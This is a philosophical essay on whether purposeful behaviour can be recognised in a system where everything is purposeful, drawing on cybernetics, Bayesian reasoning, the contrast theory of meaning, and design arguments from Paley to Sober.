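# Recognising purpose in a system that is purposeful throughout

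## What it means for a system to be purposeful throughout

Purposeful behaviour is behaviour directed at an end, such as a cat's pursuit of a mouse or a thermostat's control of a room's temperature. Philosophers, engineers and psychologists have proposed many ways of recognising it, and most rely on a comparison with something purposeless, such as the cat's path with that of a falling stone. Some philosophical doctrines, however, hold that everything has an end, including falling stones. If such a doctrine were true, there would be nothing purposeless to compare the cat with, and it is unclear what could then count as evidence that the cat, or anything else, has a purpose.

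Suppose an observer has spent a lifetime in a workshop that contains only goal-seeking machines. Torpedoes follow moving targets and thermostats hold their settings. An electronic rat, like the one the systems theorist Russell Ackoff described in 1971, finds its way through mazes. It turns right when it runs into a wall, tries the opposite direction if it meets another wall, and goes back the way it came if that fails too. A visitor asks which of these machines have goals. The observer can sort them by size, by speed, or by where they end up, but no sorting will separate machines with goals from machines without them, because every machine in the workshop has a goal. "All of them" is the right answer, but it is hard to see how the observer could have learned it, or what in the workshop would make it a better answer than "none of them".

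Here, "goal-directed" means the same as "purposeful". A system is purposeful throughout if every process in it is purposeful, so it contains no purposeless example. A universal teleological principle (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) is the claim that every process is directed at some end. The workshop is not strictly purposeful throughout, since dust presumably settles on the benches, but a universal principle would have to cover that process too.

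According to an encyclopedia entry titled *Teleology*, Aristotle implied that all objects act for an end, so that even a rock has an inherent purpose, if only to be a good solid rock. In *Teleology*, the philosopher Matthew Tugby (2024) discusses a related modern view that every causal power points towards its own exercise, as fragility points towards breaking. Tugby uses "goal-directed" more narrowly than "end-directed". An electron's charge would have an end, but only a complex system that can reach the same result by different routes, and adjust when something blocks one of them, would have a goal. This distinguishes systems that have goals from those that don't. But on this view no causal power lacks an end, so there is nothing to contrast the electron's charge with, and it is still unclear how to tell that the charge has an end.

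### Made for a purpose, used for one, behaving purposefully

Most later work starts from, or argues with, the definition of purposeful behaviour in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early text of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines). Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they meant a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or in space, to some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but kept the concept because they thought it unavoidable and useful.

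They also rejected the view that all machines are purposeful, and their examples distinguish things that ordinary speech treats as the same. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement, though orderly, is not purposeful on their definition, because the hands are not heading towards any final condition. People use a gun for definite purposes, but reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself performs, and its owner can just as well fire it at random. Designers of roulette wheels specifically try to make them behave without purpose. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism differs from all of these because its own behaviour is directed towards a goal.

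A workshop could be full of clocks, guns and roulette wheels, all made for a purpose, without anything in it behaving purposefully. Similarly, a believer can hold that God made each stone for a reason without taking a view on whether stones pursue ends when they fall.

Having a function is also different from behaving purposefully. Tugby points out that coat pegs and fridge magnets perform functions in our activities but are too simple to pursue anything themselves. The distinction needs more care in living things, because their functions need not involve a designer or user. In an earlier entry also titled *Teleology*, the philosopher Morton Beckner (1967) proposed that an activity is a function because of its role in the economy of the organism, and purposive because of the way it is controlled. On his account, excreting urine is a function of the kidney but not a purposive activity, while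 temperature regulation in mammals is both. When a male moth homes in on a female's scent, its behaviour is purposeful and normally serves the species too. If somebody has put the scent on a surface coated with insecticide, the moth's behaviour is just as purposeful, but it serves no function and kills the moth.

The visitor's question was about behaviour, and so is the puzzle.

### Wholes and parts

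A system can have a purpose without its parts having any, and the reverse also happens. Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, gave an example with two controllers in a room. One turns the lights on whenever the illumination drops below a certain level. The other turns them off whenever the illumination exceeds a level that is lower than what the lights provide. Each controller alone maintains a state, but together they turn the lights on and off forever and maintain no state.

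A system can also do things that none of its parts can do alone. In another of Ackoff's examples, one device closes the windows when a room cools, and a second turns on the furnace if the room is still too cold a little later. Neither device has a choice of response. Ackoff called the pair goal-seeking because it responds in one way and then another until the room is warm.

Ackoff reserved the word "purposeful" for a system that selects its ends as well as its means, as people do. Thermostats and electronic rats do not qualify. Neither does a computer programmed to play both checkers and tic-tac-toe, since an outside instruction usually determines which game it tries to win. In this sense, an organism is a purposeful whole with no purposeful parts, while an organisation is a purposeful whole with at least two purposeful members. Managing Research Library's *system type* also sorts systems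 by whether the parts and the whole are purposeful, and adds the case where neither has a purpose of its own and any purpose lies outside the system. Ackoff mentions a committee that cannot agree, which comes close to the remaining combination of purposeful parts and a whole without purpose, because every member wants something but the group does nothing.

In Ackoff's usage, then, no organism could be purposeful throughout, and none of the machines in the workshop is purposeful at all. The broader sense, in which a homing torpedo is purposeful, makes the puzzle hard.

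Even in the broad sense, a universal principle requires more than that each part of a system has an end. If every process has an end, then the flickering of Ackoff's lights must have one too, in addition to the two ends of the controllers that produce it. The principle must also hold for the wires in each controller and whatever the wires are made of. Showing that a body consists of cells which all regulate themselves shows something about only one level of the body.

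### Two observers

The observer in the workshop does not know that everything there has a goal. Another person might walk in already convinced that it does, because they accept a universal principle on philosophical or religious grounds. We can call the first the resident and the second the believer, since they face different problems.

Someone who believes that everything in a system is purposeful will say that a torpedo in it has a purpose without examining the torpedo, and would say the same of a roulette wheel. The answer may well be true, but it isn't based on evidence from the torpedo's behaviour, and it is not obvious what the torpedo could do to make the believer more or less confident.

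The resident's difficulty is more basic, because a person who has met only goal-seeking machines may never have had reason to form the idea of a goal. The resident has words for fast and slow, and for hot and cold, because the machines differ in speed and temperature. A word for a feature that everything has would not distinguish one thing from another, and it is an open question how anyone would come to need it.

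Someone can believe that everything has a purpose while living in a mixed world, where purposeless things are plentiful and only the doctrine prevents anyone from counting them as such. Ordinary people may partly share this belief. Tugby cites recent work in experimental philosophy which suggests that "folk" intuitions about the world are thoroughly teleological. Such intuitions fall well short of a universal principle, though, since someone can feel that rain is for the plants and still treat a cat and a stone quite differently.

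### Where a contrast can come from

The resident lacks a contrast class, which is a set of actual things that lack a property, against which the things that have it stand out. A roulette wheel would provide that contrast for the torpedo. Rosenblueth and colleagues remarked that each division in their classification picks out one interesting feature and leaves "an amorphous remainder", but in the workshop that remainder is empty because everything there is purposeful.

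The resident can still describe how the torpedo would behave if it had no goal, and ask whether that description predicts its behaviour better or worse than one in terms of goals. The goal-free description is a hypothesis, so nothing that fits it needs to exist. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make this comparison in *Agents and Devices*, where a "device" is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" is described by what it optimises. For a falling stone, the goal-free description can predict better. If we say the stone "wants" to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly. In the paper's simple test world, a device is a table that assigns one of four moves to each of 24 situations. There are more than 10<sup>14</sup> possible tables, but none of these devices has to be built to be used in the comparison.

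Another comparison is the counterfactual contrast, between what a system does and what the same system would do if circumstances or consequences were different. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that is set to strike a luminous object but is insensitive to light. If the object stays still, this machine and one that steers by the light may both hit it, along paths that look the same. If the object moved, only the machine that steers by the light would follow it. The resident could draw such a contrast with a single torpedo and a movable target, but that might show only that the torpedo is sensitive to targets, not that it has a purpose.

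Formal work on agents expresses these comparisons using two terms. A policy specifies a system's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or its right. Its policy might be to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utility function under consideration gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The paper compares this mouse with one that chooses its direction at random. That random choice is the baseline, the particular purposeless behaviour with which a measure compares the observed behaviour.

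### Definitions that admit everything

This matters in practice for the theory of agents, because a definition of agency that includes everything cannot distinguish agents from anything else. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) notes a basic sense of the word in which "anything that does anything is an agent". Rosenblueth and colleagues had seen the same problem with "behavior". They defined it as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and said the term would be too broad to be useful without adjectives to restrict it.

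Goals bring the problem back in a less obvious form. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, one can always write down a utility function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does, and any way of measuring goal-directedness has to block this move somehow, or every policy will come out as perfectly goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar complaint from another side. They take the cheese away. With no cheese to find, every route is as good as every other, and a mouse wandering at random looks no different from a mouse in search of cheese. A definition that asks only whether behaviour fits the pursuit of a goal is, they conclude, too permissive unless someone qualifies it. (The 2024 measure does give the mouse a score of zero here, but it gives every possible mouse the same score.)

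Some recent authors respond by defining agency narrowly. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires goal-directed behaviour with planning over several steps, which excludes systems that merely react. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) excludes a robot on a preset path, because the robot does not generate its course in pursuit of a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats "What is an agent?" as an open question and asks for precise definitions of goal and belief that could measure a system's goals and beliefs "or lack thereof". That final phrase makes the request demanding, because a test for goals has to be able to come out negative.

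Every torpedo in the workshop steers by its target, so every torpedo counts as purposeful under both the tight definition and the loosest one. Even the tight definition therefore leaves the resident without a contrast class. The two definitions differ on the robot that follows a preset path, which is not in the workshop. The loose definition includes that robot and every other conceivable thing, so "everything here has a goal" is true by definition. Under the tight definition, the same sentence is a claim about the workshop that could have been false.

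## The argument that a universal purpose cannot be detected

The resident's trouble in the workshop suggests a general argument that if everything has a purpose, nobody could find out that anything does. People who find this convincing may mean that the word "purposeful" would lose its meaning, that no observation could support calling a process purposeful, or that nothing would distinguish purposeful processes from the rest. These are separate arguments, and a reader can reject any one of them and keep the others.

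### Whether the word would still mean anything

The argument from meaning runs as follows:

1. A word has a meaning only if there is something it does not apply to.
2. If every process is purposeful, there is no process to which "purposeful" does not apply.
3. So if every process is purposeful, "purposeful" means nothing when people apply it to processes.

The opening premise is the contrast theory of meaning. It was popular in ordinary language philosophy, a mid-twentieth-century movement, strongest at Oxford, that approached philosophical problems by examining how people use words. *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments* (Grant, 1956) quotes an early statement of the theory by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. Suppose a philosopher persuades everyone that all words are really vague. "Vague" would then have to cover everything that "vague" and "clear" used to cover between them, which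 it could not do, because the contrast with clearness was part of its meaning. People would drop the word as useless and then need a new pair of words for the old distinction. Passmore's *A Hundred Years of Philosophy* reports a similar argument by Wittgenstein about pain. He held that "I know that I am in pain" could make sense only in contrast with something like "I rather think I am in pain". Since nobody can sensibly say that about their own pain, he concluded that the claim to know it is meaningless too.

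How much this proves depends on what kind of contrast a word needs. *Excluded-Opposite Arguments* (1981), a doctoral dissertation, separates a strong form of the theory, which requires the opposite to exist, from a weak form, which requires only that it be conceivable. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle relied on the strong form when he argued that coins could not all be counterfeit, since there would be no answer to the question "Counterfeits of what?"

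The strong form is false. Every physical object has a location, yet the phrase "has a location" is clear. It is also useful, because someone who knows that the keys are not in the drawer can infer that they are somewhere else. Telling a person that their keys have a location would tell them nothing new, but a statement can be uninformative to everyone and still be meaningful and true. Grant gives a different kind of counterexample, in which art historians discover that Vermeer painted none of the pictures attributed to him. "All Vermeers are false" would then describe the situation well, although there would be no genuine Vermeer to compare them with. People would understand it because they distinguish the genuine from the false in many other things, such as banknotes and antiques.

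Singer, in *The Polarity Fallacy*, identifies the mistake behind the strong form. Two terms are conceptually polar if nobody can understand one without the other, and existentially polar if one cannot have an instance unless the other does too. "Husband" and "wife" are polar in both ways, but many pairs are polar only conceptually. The fallacy is to infer existential polarity from conceptual polarity. Undergraduates do this when they argue that God had to allow evil so that people could know what good is. Singer replies that description or imagination can supply any contrast people need, just as children understand what the boogeyman is without ever meeting him.

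A better-known attack came from the anthropologist Ernest Gellner in *Words and Things*, a 1959 polemic that made ordinary language philosophy a public controversy in Britain. Gellner counted the contrast theory among the movement's "four pillars" and argued that it undermines itself. If every meaningful term needs a contrast, then "contrast" needs one too, so language must sometimes work without contrasts. This argument is not very persuasive. In *The 'Contrast Theory of Meaning'*, a post on a philosophy forum, cherryorchard (2024) answers that a theory of how words work does not require some words to work differently, just as an account of what cars are for does not require some cars to be for something else. The theory requires only that there be things other than words and relations other than contrast.

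Gellner also borrowed a joke from the philosopher George Santayana, in which very poor Spanish peasants eat nothing but lentils, so their diet contains no contrast to lentils, so they must eat nothing at all. But *The Strange Death of Ordinary Language Philosophy* (Uschanov 2001) summarises Gellner's own account of the theory as saying that a meaningful term needs only a *possible* counterexample, and the peasants can presumably imagine bread. (Uschanov thinks Gellner caricatured his opponents throughout.) The joke does illustrate a different error, which is to draw a conclusion about things from a problem with the word that describes them. For example, the torpedoes in the workshop would still chase their targets even if nobody there had a word for it.

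Gellner's remaining objection seems to deserve more attention than either of these. He held that much valuable thinking revises contrasts rather than respecting them. A person who denies that witches exist is right to ignore the contrast between good and bad witches. Refining a concept that has no contrast can also create one. If so, the resident's lack of a word for goals may be temporary.

The weak form has fared better. According to *Excluded-Opposite Arguments*, both Grant and John Passmore, the historian of philosophy mentioned above, confused the two forms when they criticised arguments from excluded opposites. They mostly criticised the strong form, and the dissertation finds Passmore's one criticism of the weak form invalid. This is a little unfair to Grant, whose main example does bear on the weak form. Grant imagines a world where every surface is either flat or concave. Its inhabitants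 could have a word for concave surfaces, and apply it to exactly the surfaces that English speakers do, without ever having conceived of a convex one. This shows that a word does not need any *particular* opposite. But the inhabitants can still compare concave surfaces with flat ones, while the resident of the workshop has no equivalent of the flat surface.

Grant also concedes that "Everything is material" is meaningless in the ordinary sense of "material", because it leaves nothing for the word to exclude. It may still draw attention to an analogy or express a theory, such as the view that the laws of psychology are special cases of those of physics. "All words are vague" avoids this difficulty because it covers only words, so "vague" keeps its ordinary uses for outlines and memories. "Every process is purposeful" is nearly as general as "Everything is material", but it avoids the difficulty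 if its defenders can describe a purposeless process, even one that never occurs. This is easy for those who call a process purposeful only if it corrects for obstacles, but the argument from meaning succeeds against those who call anything that happens purposeful, because they can't describe such a process.

### Whether anything could count as evidence

Singer allows that in a world lit everywhere, all the time, people might never notice the light. The light would exist and the word could have a meaning, but there might be no way to find out that it applied. The corresponding argument about purpose has these steps:

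1. An observation is evidence that a process has a purpose only if it is more probable when the process has a purpose than when it has none.
2. If every process has a purpose, there are no processes without one.
3. So if every process has a purpose, no observation is evidence that a process has one.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise compares two hypotheses an observer is considering, while the second describes how the world is. An observer who does not know that every process has a purpose can still ask how probable an observation would be if a particular process had none. To be valid, the argument needs the further premise that the observer is already certain that every process has a purpose.

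Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on that addition. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If H is the hypothesis that a process is purposeful and E is what an observer sees, then:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

In words, the odds of purpose after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of E if the process is purposeful divided by the probability of E if it isn't. A ratio above 1 is evidence of purpose, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

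Suppose the resident knocks a machine off course ten times and it recovers every time. Assume that a purposeful machine recovers from each knock with probability 0.9, since good mechanisms sometimes fail, that a purposeless one recovers with probability 0.5, and that the trials are independent. The perfect record then has probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.349, if the machine is purposeful, and 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.00098, if it is purposeless. The likelihood ratio is 1.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 357, in favour of purpose. Ten failures would give a ratio of 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million to one against purpose. Eight recoveries out of ten favour purpose by about 4.4 to 1, but seven count against it by about 2 to 1, because three failures are a lot for a machine that should fail one time in ten.

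The effect on an observer depends on where the observer starts:

| Probability of purpose beforehand | After ten recoveries | After ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.78 | about 1 in a billion |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999997 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is for a believer, whose P(H) is 1. P(not-H) is then 0, so the rival hypothesis contributes nothing to the calculation and the probability of purpose stays at 1 after either record. (The exception is an outcome that H makes strictly impossible, for which the rule is undefined.) A believer who watches ten failures has seen an outcome they gave one chance in ten billion, and may well conclude that the machine is broken or that its target is somewhere else, but will not conclude that it has no purpose.

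In the row above, someone who is 99.99% sure that a machine has a purpose sounds much like the believer, but ten failures lower that person's confidence to about one in a thousand. Evidence fails to change a person's mind only if they are certain, and someone can accept a universal principle without being certain of it.

The same rule applies to the principle itself. Suppose an observer gives even odds to the claim that every machine in the workshop is purposeful, and thinks that if the claim is false, each machine still has a half chance of being purposeful. Ten recoveries by one machine then multiply the odds on the universal claim by just under 2. One machine's record could hardly raise them further, because about half the machines would be expected to be purposeful even if the claim were false. Perfect records from twenty machines would multiply the odds by nearly a million, provided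 that the machines would be purposeful or not independently of one another if the claim were false. Ten failures by a single machine would cut the odds by a factor of almost five million. A universal claim about purpose can therefore gain and lose support like any other if its defenders are willing to commit to probabilities of this kind, but defenders of actual universal principles are often unwilling to do so.

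All these figures depend on the 0.5, and the resident has never seen a purposeless machine from which to estimate it. But the resident could calculate it from a description. If a machine can turn only left or right after a knock, and only one turn brings it back, a machine that turns at random recovers half the time. The choice of description matters a great deal. If a purposeless machine would recover with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio for the same perfect record falls from 357 to about 3.2, and at 0.9 the record is not evidence at all. Formal measures of goal-directedness also have to make a choice like this.

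### Whether anything could tell purposeful processes apart

The remaining argument is about sorting:

1. An observation can help to sort things by a label only if the label varies among them.
2. In a system that is purposeful throughout, the label "purposeful" never varies.
3. So no observation can help to sort the processes in such a system by whether they are purposeful.

This argument is sound, and information theory gives a short proof. The entropy of a label measures, in bits, how uncertain a person is about the label of a randomly drawn item when they know how common each label is. If a share *p* of the machines are purposeful, the entropy is −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*). It is 1 bit when half of the machines are purposeful, about 0.47 bits when nine in ten are, and zero when all of them are. The information that an observation carries about a label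 is the average amount by which it reduces this entropy, so it can never exceed the entropy itself. When every machine is purposeful, therefore, a machine's speed, wiring and entire history of behaviour carry no information about whether it is purposeful.

This result is narrower than it may appear, because the calculation uses the true share of purposeful machines, which the resident does not know. An observer who is undecided between "all of them" and "none of them" still has one bit of uncertainty about the workshop as a whole. The ten knocks are evidence about that question, even though they do not help to distinguish one machine from another.

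The result also doesn't cover other facts about purposes. Suppose two thermostats look alike, but one keeps a room at 18 °C and the other at 22 °C. Both are purposeful, so learning either one's label provides no information. But an observer who picks one at random has 1 bit of uncertainty about its setting, and can remove it by putting the thermostat in a room at 20 °C. The thermostat set to 22 °C turns the heating on, and the other leaves it off. If each device responds correctly only nine times out of ten, a single trial still yields about 0.53 bits, and repeated trials bring the total arbitrarily close to 1 bit.

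Observations can also show how strongly a system pursues a goal. If two thermostats are set to 22 °C and somebody opens a window in winter, one may start the heating at 21.9 °C and the other only at 19 °C. Someone who is already sure that both have a goal can learn this as easily as anyone else. A believer in universal purpose can therefore learn more from observation than the argument might suggest, because the principle settles whether a process has a purpose but leaves open what the purpose is.

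This variation may also help the resident. Everything in the workshop has a goal, but the thermostat set to 18 °C lacks the goal of keeping a room at 22 °C. For every particular goal, then, there are things that lack it. The resident could learn to recognise several particular goals and then form the general idea of having a goal, much as a person who knows many places can form the idea of having a location. However, the resident can also describe the difference between the thermostats without mentioning goals, by saying that one turns the heating on below 22 °C and the other below 18 °C. The trial in the 20 °C room supports both descriptions equally, so it can show which goal a thermostat has only to someone who already has grounds for thinking that it has one.

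### How people discovered something without exceptions

Universal facts can be discovered, as gravitation shows. Newton's law, published in 1687, holds that every body attracts every other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. No one had an exempt body for comparison, and no one has found one since.

Newton did not need an example of an unattracted body, because he could work out how one would move. A moving body with no force acting on it keeps going in a straight line at a constant speed, so a moon that the Earth did not attract would fly off along a tangent to its orbit. The real Moon falls away from that line towards the Earth. It is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the Earth's surface is, so the inverse-square law implies that the Earth's pull on it should be 60<sup>2</sup>, or 3,600,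 times weaker than on an apple. An apple falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Moon falls about the same distance in a minute, as it would under a pull 3,600 times weaker. The purposeless example in the argument about purpose corresponds to the unattracted moon, which exists only in a calculation.

Gravitation differs from purpose in ways that weaken the comparison. Its strength varies with mass and distance, so Newton could compare a strong pull with a weak one, but there is no agreed scale on which all purposes vary in this way. Gravitation also had many apparent exceptions. Aristotle thought that fire naturally moves up and that the heavens naturally move in circles, and for centuries many people would have cited a flame or a planet as something that does not fall. Physicists found out only later that these were not real exceptions. A believer who lives among stones and roulette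 wheels is in a similar position, since these appear to have no purpose. The resident has no apparent exceptions and would have to invent something without purpose to make the comparison.

### Lacking a sample, lacking a rival, and having ruled the rival out

Gravitation shows that a missing sample need not prevent discovery. The lack of one still handicaps the resident, who cannot check a guess about how a purposeless machine behaves or even be sure of having the right concept. Grant describes a child who grows up in a room where everything is either red or blue, then comes out and sees something yellow. The child will call it blue if "blue" had meant only "not red", but will have no word for it if the child had learned to pick out blue itself. Nobody could have told which it was while the child was still in the room. Similarly, the resident might have to see a roulette wheel before anyone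 could tell whether the resident's word for torpedoes and thermostats had meant "goal-directed" or only something like "machine". But the resident can do without a sample if some theory supplies the probabilities.

Lacking a rival hypothesis is worse. The resident may have seen a thousand recoveries and have no idea how often a machine without a goal would recover. The resident then cannot assign a value to P(E | not-H) or calculate a likelihood ratio, so a thousand recoveries are no more useful than ten. More observations of the same kind will not help, but a new idea might, and the resident could have it without leaving the workshop. Arguments that infer a designer from the order of nature have the same problem when nobody can say what an undesigned world would look like.

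The believer may have a sample and a rival hypothesis, and be able to state exactly how a purposeless torpedo would behave, but has given that hypothesis a probability of zero. That certainty may come from a definition of "purposeful" loose enough to cover anything that happens, or from a conviction that a stricter definition always applies. These cases differ, although in both the believer will accept no evidence against the principle. *Excluded-Opposite Arguments* criticises the philosopher Alice Ambrose for an assumption that comes close to equating them, namely that if metaphysicians refuse to let evidence count against a claim, the claim must be logically necessary and so trivial. Even if ten failures do not change the believer's mind, the claim that the torpedo is homing on a target may still be false, and an observer who starts by giving it a probability of 0.9999 can find that out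 from the same ten failures.

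## Inferring design when everything may be designed

The oldest dispute over evidence of purpose concerns the design argument, which infers a maker of nature from the order in it. *The Argument from Design* (Gregory, 2009) quotes a version that Cicero wrote in 45 BCE. Cicero reasoned that anyone who sees a sundial or a water clock knows that it tells the time by design, so the universe, which contains the clocks and their makers, could not lack purpose and intelligence.

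The argument is about what a maker intended, not whether a thing's own behaviour aims at a goal, so clocks are clear examples here. But someone who thinks a maker intended everything has nothing unintended to compare things with. Someone who thinks everything pursues an end has much the same difficulty.

### The watch and the stone

The English clergyman William Paley gave the argument its best-known form in *Natural Theology* (1802). If a walker on a heath kicked a stone and were asked how it came to be there, he might answer that, for all anyone knows, it had lain there forever. That answer would not work for a watch, because its parts fit together for a purpose. A coiled spring pulls a chain, the chain turns a series of wheels, and the sizes of the wheels make the pointer go round in a fixed time. The wheels are brass so that they do not rust, and the cover is glass so that the hour can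 be seen. If the parts had a different shape or order, the watch would not move or would not tell the time. Paley concluded that the watch must have had a maker.

He then argued that the same reasoning applies to living things. An eye focuses light as a telescope does, and a fish has a rounder lens than a land animal because it takes a more curved surface to focus light coming from water.

Paley also answered several objections in advance. He argued that a watch still shows design if it runs badly or has parts whose use nobody can discover. If the watch produced other watches, that would explain where the next watch came from but not why its parts fit together, just as a stream that grinds corn did not build the mill. Attributing the watch to the laws of metal would not remove the need for a designer either, since "a law presupposes an agent".

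This last answer creates a problem for the contrast with the stone. Stones obey laws too, so if every law needs an agent, the stone depends on one as much as the watch does. Paley accepted this, since he believed in a creator of everything. The American writer George H. Smith objected to arguments of this kind in *Atheism: The Case Against God* (1974), on the grounds that we recognise artefacts by how they differ from what nature produces, so calling nature itself an artefact destroys the basis of the comparison.

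The best reply is that a thing can be designed without being evidence of design. Suppose a visitor to a garden sees tulips in straight rows beside a patch of nettles, and infers from the tulips that there is a gardener. The visitor then learns that the gardener sowed the nettles too, to attract butterflies. The tulips are still good evidence of a gardener, because plants rarely form straight rows by themselves, whether or not someone sowed these nettles.

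Paley's text fits this reply fairly well. He says that he could not discover in the stone what he found in the watch, but never that nobody made the stone. The philosopher Marie George points out in *Thomistic Rebuttal of Some Common Objections to Paley’s Argument From Design* (2015) that Paley also leaves minerals and the heavenly bodies out of the argument, because they do not appear to have distinct parts. Yet he thought that even the parts of animals and plants that make poor evidence of design had their proper purposes. People understood the laws of mechanics better than those of chemistry, so a joint or a lens was clearer evidence than a chemical process in the body.

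Paley offered a reason why some things in a designed world should reveal design more clearly than others. As Gregory recounts, he asked why an all-powerful God would use lenses and muscles instead of simply giving animals sight. He answered that rational creatures could come to know God's existence and wisdom only through such contrivances. A world that God designed throughout could therefore still contain a visible contrast, because God would have put it there for people to notice.

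I think this defends the inference from the watch well, but it does not extend that inference to the stone. The visitor learned from some other source who sowed the nettles, and could not have worked it out from the tulips. George accepts a similar limit. On George's reading, Paley's argument leads only to an intelligent cause of some particular complex feature, such as the eye, whereas Aquinas argued from all natural bodies.

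### Hume's missing universes

The garden example also assumes that the visitor knows how plants grow without a gardener. In *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, David Hume had already asked how we could know how a universe would form without a designer. Philo, the sceptic in the dialogue, says that we can infer one kind of object from another when we have always observed the two together. We have seen builders put up houses, so a house is evidence of a builder. But there is only one universe, and nobody has watched a universe form, with or without a designer.

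Cleanthes, who defends the design argument, replies that a quibbler could have said the same to Copernicus, since no one had seen other earths move. Philo answers that we do see other earths move, because the Moon and Venus turn about their centres and the planets go round the Sun. Copernicus therefore had a sample of other earths to reason from, whereas the defender of design has no such sample of universes.

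Paley held that we could infer that a watch had a maker just as well if we had never seen anyone make one. He noted that hardly anyone knows how craftsmen turn oval picture frames, but nobody doubts that craftsmen make them. This answers Hume only in part, because a person who has never seen a watchmaker has still seen people make other things, and has seen stones, which people don't make.

George suggests reading Paley's argument as a deduction, which would need no sample. Its premises are that an intelligent being causes the order in anything whose many parts are ordered to a goal, and that the eye has such parts. It follows that an intelligent being caused the eye's order. The watch only helps us see that the first premise is true. George admits, however, that some people deny this premise, so it does not seem self-evident, and Darwin's theory of natural selection gives them a reason to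 deny it. George thinks Paley could reply that blind causes may produce an eye without explaining why its parts serve an end. Darwin, who had found Paley's argument convincing as a student, came to think that natural selection had defeated it.

### Any world at all

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, made a different complaint in *Pragmatism* (1907). The causes of anything in nature must have been sufficient to produce it, so they will always look well suited to the result. James's example was the 1902 eruption of Mont Pelée on the Caribbean island of Martinique. All of previous history was needed to leave exactly those ruined houses, corpses and sunken ships in those positions. France had to colonise the island, and the United States had to exist and send ships there. If God had wanted precisely that outcome, the centuries of preparation would show exquisite intelligence.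 The same could be said of any conceivable world, orderly or chaotic, so James concluded that the bare word "design" explains nothing until someone specifies the kind of design and designer.

Ten coins in a row can show 1,024 patterns of heads and tails. Suppose an observer finds an irregular pattern and proposes that someone wanted exactly that one. The pattern has a probability of 1 under this hypothesis and 1/1,024 under random tossing, so the likelihood ratio favours design by 1,024 to 1. But the observer chose the designer's wish after seeing the coins, and could have made the same case for any pattern. If the hypothesis is only that someone arranged the coins, and every pattern is equally likely to be the one they wanted, the probability is 1/1,024 either way and the ratio is 1.

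The result changes if the observer knows how people tend to arrange coins. If they choose all heads one time in ten, a row of ten heads favours an arranger over chance by about 102 to 1.

### Sober's version of the argument

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, in *Evidence and Evolution* (2008) and earlier work, treats the design argument as a comparison of this kind. An observation favours design if it is more probable with a designer at work than without one, and judging this does not require a collection of universes. Hume's objection applies to arguments that generalise from observed cases, so on Sober's account it does not refute this version. But the comparison does not establish that design is probable overall. Gremlins bowling in the attic would make a rumbling noise there very likely, but hearing the noise is a poor reason to believe in gremlins.

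The likelihood version still needs two probabilities. We have a fair idea of both for the watch, because we know what people want and can make, and we know roughly what metal does when nobody works it. Sober's main doubt about the eye is that, without independent evidence of a designer's aims and abilities, we cannot say how probable it is that the designer would give animals eyes like theirs. We also cannot assume that the designer wanted such eyes, since that repeats the mistake with the coins.

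The probability of the evidence without design depends on which undesigned process we consider. Random combinations of matter would almost never produce an eye. Natural selection makes useful organs far more probable than random combination does, and it also leads us to expect some awkward ones. Gregory gives the example of the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box by way of the chest, where it loops under the aorta. In a giraffe, this detour makes the nerve more than two metres long. This route is much less surprising if giraffes inherited it from ancestors with short necks than if an engineer was trying to keep the nerve short.

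There is no agreed way to work out what the universe as a whole would probably be like if no one had designed it. Natural selection does not help, because it needs things that reproduce. So Sober's version of the argument does not in principle require the other universes that Hume said we lack, but observing them would have been an obvious way to estimate a probability it needs.

### Flints that nobody made

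Archaeologists are better placed to recognise design because they can examine stones that certainly had no maker. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram notes in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that stone tools can be very difficult to tell from naturally broken rocks, and that archaeologists have done so largely by comparing them with known examples. This method works badly for the earliest tools, which are the crudest and have no known predecessors.

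In the late nineteenth century Benjamin Harrison, a shopkeeper in the Kent village of Ightham, collected roughly chipped flints from the chalk plateau nearby. The geologist Joseph Prestwich accepted them as tools, and they became known as eoliths, or "dawn stones". If people had made them, people had lived in Britain far earlier than anyone had thought.

Sceptics looked for places where flints broke without a toolmaker. The French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule reported in 1905 that machines churning flinty chalk in water at a cement works near Mantes produced stones very like eoliths. The machines had a purpose, but nobody at the works wanted chipped flints. In 1920 the English geologist Samuel Hazzledine Warren described similar flints from beneath the Thanet Sand, which the sea laid down more than fifty million years ago. No toolmaker could have reached them there, so pressure and movement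 in the ground must have chipped them.

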